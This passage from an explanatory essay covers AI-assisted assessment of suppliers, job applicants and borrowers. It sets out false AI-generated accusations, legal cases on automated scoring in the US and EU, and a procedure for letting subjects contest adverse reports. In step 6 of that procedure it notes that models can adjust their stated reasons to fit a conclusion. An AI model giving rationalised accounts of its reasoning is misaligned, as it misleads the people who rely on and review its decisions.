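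Unsupported claims were the earliest warning sign in the *Toolflation* experiment. Within three rewrites, every market where buyers' success collapsed had a higher level of these claims than any mild market ever reached. This happened either before success first fell or in the same round.

The second sign is harder to see because the pump maker normally learns only how the suppliers it accepts turn out. It could occasionally test parts from suppliers that scored just below the cutoff. If those parts are as good as the ones from suppliers just above it, the score isn't helping the pump maker choose between suppliers near the cutoff.

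These signs are reasons to doubt the measure before doubting any one supplier. When scores cluster at 650, the cluster includes the capable supplier that started at 610. The pump maker should test that supplier's fittings rather than mark it down for having learned the rules.

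## Reaching a decision the subject can challenge

Each of these checks and defences will sometimes count against an honest supplier, and often only the supplier can spot the mistake. It knows whether anyone has sued it, which batches it shipped and who might want to harm it. A buyer that rejects the supplier without showing it the evidence won't learn any of this.

### How honest subjects get bad reports

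AI systems confuse people and firms with similar names. In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI summary wrongly described him as a sex offender, apparently because it had mixed him up with another man.

Two related publishing companies in Germany took Google to court over a similar problem. According to a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), Google's search box suggested the German word for "scam" after one company's name. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview, the summary above the search results, which answered "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning didn't mention either publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with that business.

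Google pointed out that customers also had real complaints about the publishers, including some about subscriptions that customers had paid for and never received. A subject with a mixed record can still be blamed for someone else's conduct, so an assessor has to check each accusation separately.

Models can also generate accusations that have no basis in fact. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number of children, which made it more believable.

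False accusations from rivals are harder to document, because a firm that loses a contract over one may never find out. Most of the evidence comes from studies of fake bad reviews and from experiments. A rival of the valve supplier could post one false sentence about the supplier, like the one about a competing software package, and if little else online discusses the supplier, nothing might contradict it.

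Defences against manipulation introduce errors too, as they did in the earlier résumé experiment. These errors are especially likely for people with short or interrupted records, because the model has little evidence to weigh against signs of manipulation. A gap in employment, for example, could mean that someone invented their career or that they spent a year in hospital.

### What a hearing is worth to the buyer

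In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the pump maker's search found adverse reports on 45 fit suppliers and 60 unfit ones. Suppose the pump maker sends each of these suppliers the report and spends $500 checking each reply, or $52,500 in total. If 36 of the fit suppliers can show that the report is wrong, the pump maker avoids 36 mistaken rejections that would have cost it $10,000 each, and is $307,500 better off after paying for the checks.

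But each unfit supplier that passes the check through persuasion costs the pump maker $200,000. The pump maker would still come out ahead if one such supplier got through, but it would lose money overall if two did. A hearing therefore makes financial sense only if the buyer verifies what suppliers tell it.

Each supplier would make $50,000 on the contract, so the 36 wrongly rejected firms would lose $1.8 million in total. A buyer that counts only its own costs will ignore this loss and offer too few hearings, which is one reason for the law to require them.

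### United States law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports that one company compiles about individuals for others to use in decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. The company must follow reasonable procedures to make each report as accurate as possible. If the person disputes something in it, the company must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it can't verify.

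An employer that uses such a report must also tell the applicant in a separate document that it will get one, and get written permission. Before it rejects anyone because of the report, it must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. After the rejection, it must send another notice that names the company that supplied the report and explains how to dispute it. The Act doesn't specify how long the employer must wait between the two notices.

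*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, concerns whether these duties apply to AI scores. Eightfold sells software that ranks applicants for large employers. The complaint alleges that the company gathers data from social media profiles and other online sources and gives applicants no chance to correct errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly scored applicants from zero to five and discarded those with low scores before a person saw their applications. The plaintiffs object to the secrecy and don't claim that the scores were biased, so they could win even if every score was fair.

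Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argued that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide when the analysis is for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's summary in *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Much may depend on where the data came from. The law firm ZwillGen notes that if applicants supplied most of it, a court could treat them as controlling what the software screens. That would be a poor reason to deny them a hearing, because an agent can misread an applicant's own résumé. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the case as undecided in October.

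Federal regulators no longer support the plaintiffs' position as clearly as they did. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance in 2024 that applied the Act to employers who use third-party information in this way, but withdrew it in May 2025, FindLaw reports. The Act itself hasn't changed. An employer that buys AI scores would still be sensible to send the notices, since they cost little compared with a class action. An employer that runs searches with its own agent probably falls outside the Act, because no other company supplied it with a report.

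In the older case against Workday, a discrimination suit, applicants allege that its screening software disadvantaged Black people, women, disabled people and people over 40. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the new claims go ahead, including one that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also ruled that California law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools look only at qualifications and that they don't make hiring decisions.

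More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class treatment for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes one of Workday's main arguments, that for most of these people "there is no evidence" its AI ever scored or ranked them. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 hadn't, yet applicants to both kinds of employer reported the same rejection or silence. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

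Workday may be right about many of these applicants, but someone who receives a standard rejection email can't tell whether a machine scored them, so they can't challenge the score. Some state and local laws now address this. New York City requires employers to notify candidates before using an automated hiring tool. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Colorado has replaced its broad AI law with narrower duties of notice and disclosure, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

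### European Union law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

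A bank is unlikely to avoid these limits by having an employee approve whatever an assessing agent recommends, because of a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score, and the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

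In February 2025 the same court decided what explanation a person can demand. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

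The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as *high-risk*, including those that screen job applicants or judge whether a person is creditworthy. Developers must build these systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. Organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them, keep the logs for at least six months and inform the people they assess. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can also ask what part the AI played in it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit scoring. An assessor should confirm the date in the amended Act before relying on the delay.

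The US credit reporting act, the GDPR and the AI Act's rules on credit scoring protect people, so they do little for the valve supplier, which is a company. The Munich court confirmed that the publishers couldn't use the GDPR because they are companies, so it relied on a right under German law that protects a company's reputation.

### The German ruling on AI Overviews

German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for a defamatory page only after someone has alerted the company to an obvious violation. LG München I decided on 28 May 2026 that this protection doesn't cover AI Overviews. Google's system had combined several pages and written new statements from them, so the court treated those statements as Google's. It banned Google from repeating most of them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

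Google argued that users know they should check an AI answer against the links. The court replied that a publisher is normally liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. It added that Google could have compared the overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and hadn't done so even after the publishers complained. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and, when told they must use an online form, did so. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and Google didn't ask for more information until 24 February.

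The ruling is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that other German courts have reached similar results, and that one of those cases may go to the Federal Court of Justice. He thinks the principle covers any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. That may be right, but a private report on a supplier isn't shown to the public, so a buyer's position is less clear. The pump maker should still do what the court expected of Google and compare each damaging sentence in the agent's report with the page it cites.

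### A procedure for reaching the decision

The steps below would suit a job applicant or a bank customer as well as the valve supplier.

1. **Record each source as the agent read it.** The saved copy should include the exact passage behind each statement in the report. If no passage supports a statement, the assessor deletes it before anyone relies on it.

2. **Label each claim.** "False", "unverified" and "not found" mean different things, and a single risk score hides the difference.

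| Label | When to use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| False | An original record, or someone with standing, contradicts the claim | Nothing, unless the subject made the claim and knew it was false |
| Unverified | A source makes the claim, but nobody entitled to do so has confirmed or denied it | Prompt a question or a test |
| Not found | The agent looked in named places and found nothing | Count only as far as those places would have shown it |

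3. **Send the subject the decisive evidence.** Evidence is decisive if the decision would change without it. The assessor can find it by removing one item at a time and assessing the subject again, but it should also remove related items together, since either of two copies may look unnecessary while the other remains. The subject should get the passage itself, with its source and date. If that would expose a whistleblower, the assessor can ask about the facts instead, for example by requesting the inspection logs for March and April.

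4. **Set a deadline.** Ten working days is reasonable for a supplier, with more time if it needs a document from a court or a former customer. The assessor should keep the contract or job open until then, because winning the argument is of little use once someone else has the place. It should also give itself a deadline to respond.

5. **Recheck at the source.** The assessor should take the subject's reply to whoever holds the original record. It shouldn't simply ask the agent to read the reply, which is one more document written by the subject. If the subject doesn't answer, the assessor still has to check what it can, since the letter may have gone to an old address.

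6. **Have a person with authority decide.** This person must have the time to read the evidence and the power to overrule the agent. They should read the sources and the reply before they see the agent's score, because models can adjust their stated reasons to fit a conclusion. The decision letter should give the actual reason and explain how to appeal to someone else.

### Whether disclosure teaches gaming

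An assessor may worry, with reason, that a rejected subject will use the evidence it is shown to cheat better next time. A supplier that learns which customer criticised it can pressure that customer, and one that sees a damaging article can try to have it taken down. A forger who learns how a detector caught a fake certificate can make a better one.

Most of this risk comes from disclosing the method, which the subject rarely needs. To correct a mistake about a late delivery, the supplier has to know which delivery it was and who reported it, but not the agent's search terms or how many points the complaint took off its score. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling similarly requires an explanation a person can use rather than a formula. The pump maker can also protect the evidence before it sends anything, by saving the article and getting the customer's account in writing. It need only tell the forger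 that the certifier has no record of the certificate.

A dishonest firm could still apply under several names and learn a little from each rejection, so the assessor should show only the evidence that decided the case. Sometimes it can't show even that. For example, a bank that reports a customer to the authorities for suspected money laundering generally isn't allowed to tell the customer. An employee who took no part in the original decision should then review the evidence, although this is a weak substitute for the customer's own challenge, since the reviewer won't know what the customer would have said.

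### Decisions that web evidence shouldn't settle

Web evidence alone shouldn't settle a decision if a mistake would do someone serious harm and a better record exists. An employer that finds an article about an applicant's supposed conviction should request an official criminal record check, where the law allows one, and ignore the article if the check contradicts it. A bank shouldn't close someone's account because of a news report about a person with the same name. Similarly, measuring a valve fitting is a better way to find out whether it meets its specification than reading any number of web pages about it.

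This rule is open to serious objections. Reporters often uncover misconduct years before a court rules on it, and many frauds never reach a court at all. Banks search adverse media because official lists are late and incomplete. Waiting for proof can also be expensive. In the earlier example, the chance that a supplier was unfit rose to 40% after a serious complaint from a real customer. Accepting that supplier would cost the pump maker $80,000 on average, while rejecting it would cost $6,000.

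When a complaint against a supplier is unproven, the pump maker should get better evidence, such as a test of parts, and decide on that rather than accept the supplier by default. If no better evidence is available in time, a private buyer may reasonably choose another supplier, but it should record the complaint as unresolved, not as true. A bank or a large employer should be slower to reject someone over an unresolved complaint, because a person may need the account or the job far more than the supplier needs one contract.

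### The valve supplier gets to reply

Before the pump maker signs, its agent repeats the search with the word "lawsuit" and reports two new items. One is a court judgment over cracked fittings against a company with the supplier's name. The other is a forum post in which an anonymous user claims that the supplier's staff skip inspections.

The supplier had looked good until then. Suppose its certificate has a likelihood ratio of 3, and its payment records and the customer's account each have a ratio of 1.5. Together they raise the odds that it is fit from 9:1 to about 61:1. Suppose also that a judgment like this is 20 times as likely, and the post twice as likely, if the supplier is unfit rather than fit.

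| Evidence included | Odds that the supplier is fit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither new item | 61:1 | Accept |
| Forum post only | 30:1 | Accept |
| Judgment only | 3:1 | Reject |
| Both | 1.5:1 | Reject |

Although the post isn't decisive like the judgment, the pump maker sends the supplier both, because the post is easy to answer and might matter if other evidence changed. It also asks about the 30 reviews that look bought, and gives the supplier ten working days to respond.

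The supplier replies that the judgment is against a different company in another state, and that it had paid a marketing agency for "review management" without asking what that involved. It denies skipping inspections and offers its logs. The pump maker looks up both companies' registration numbers in the company register and compares them with the one in the court's file. The number in the file belongs to the other company, so the pump maker labels the judgment "false" for this supplier. The claim about skipped inspections stays "unverified" because the person who posted it doesn't answer a request for dates, and the logs are the supplier's own evidence.

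The odds are now back to about 30:1, enough to accept. Because the post concerns inspections, the buyer also picks 60 fittings from a production run and measures them. All 60 meet the specification, which rules out a defect rate above about 5% in that run. The head of purchasing reads the file, awards the contract and requires an inspection of the first three deliveries. The buyer then adds the supplier's registration number to the agent's search so that it doesn't return the other company's judgment at the next renewal.
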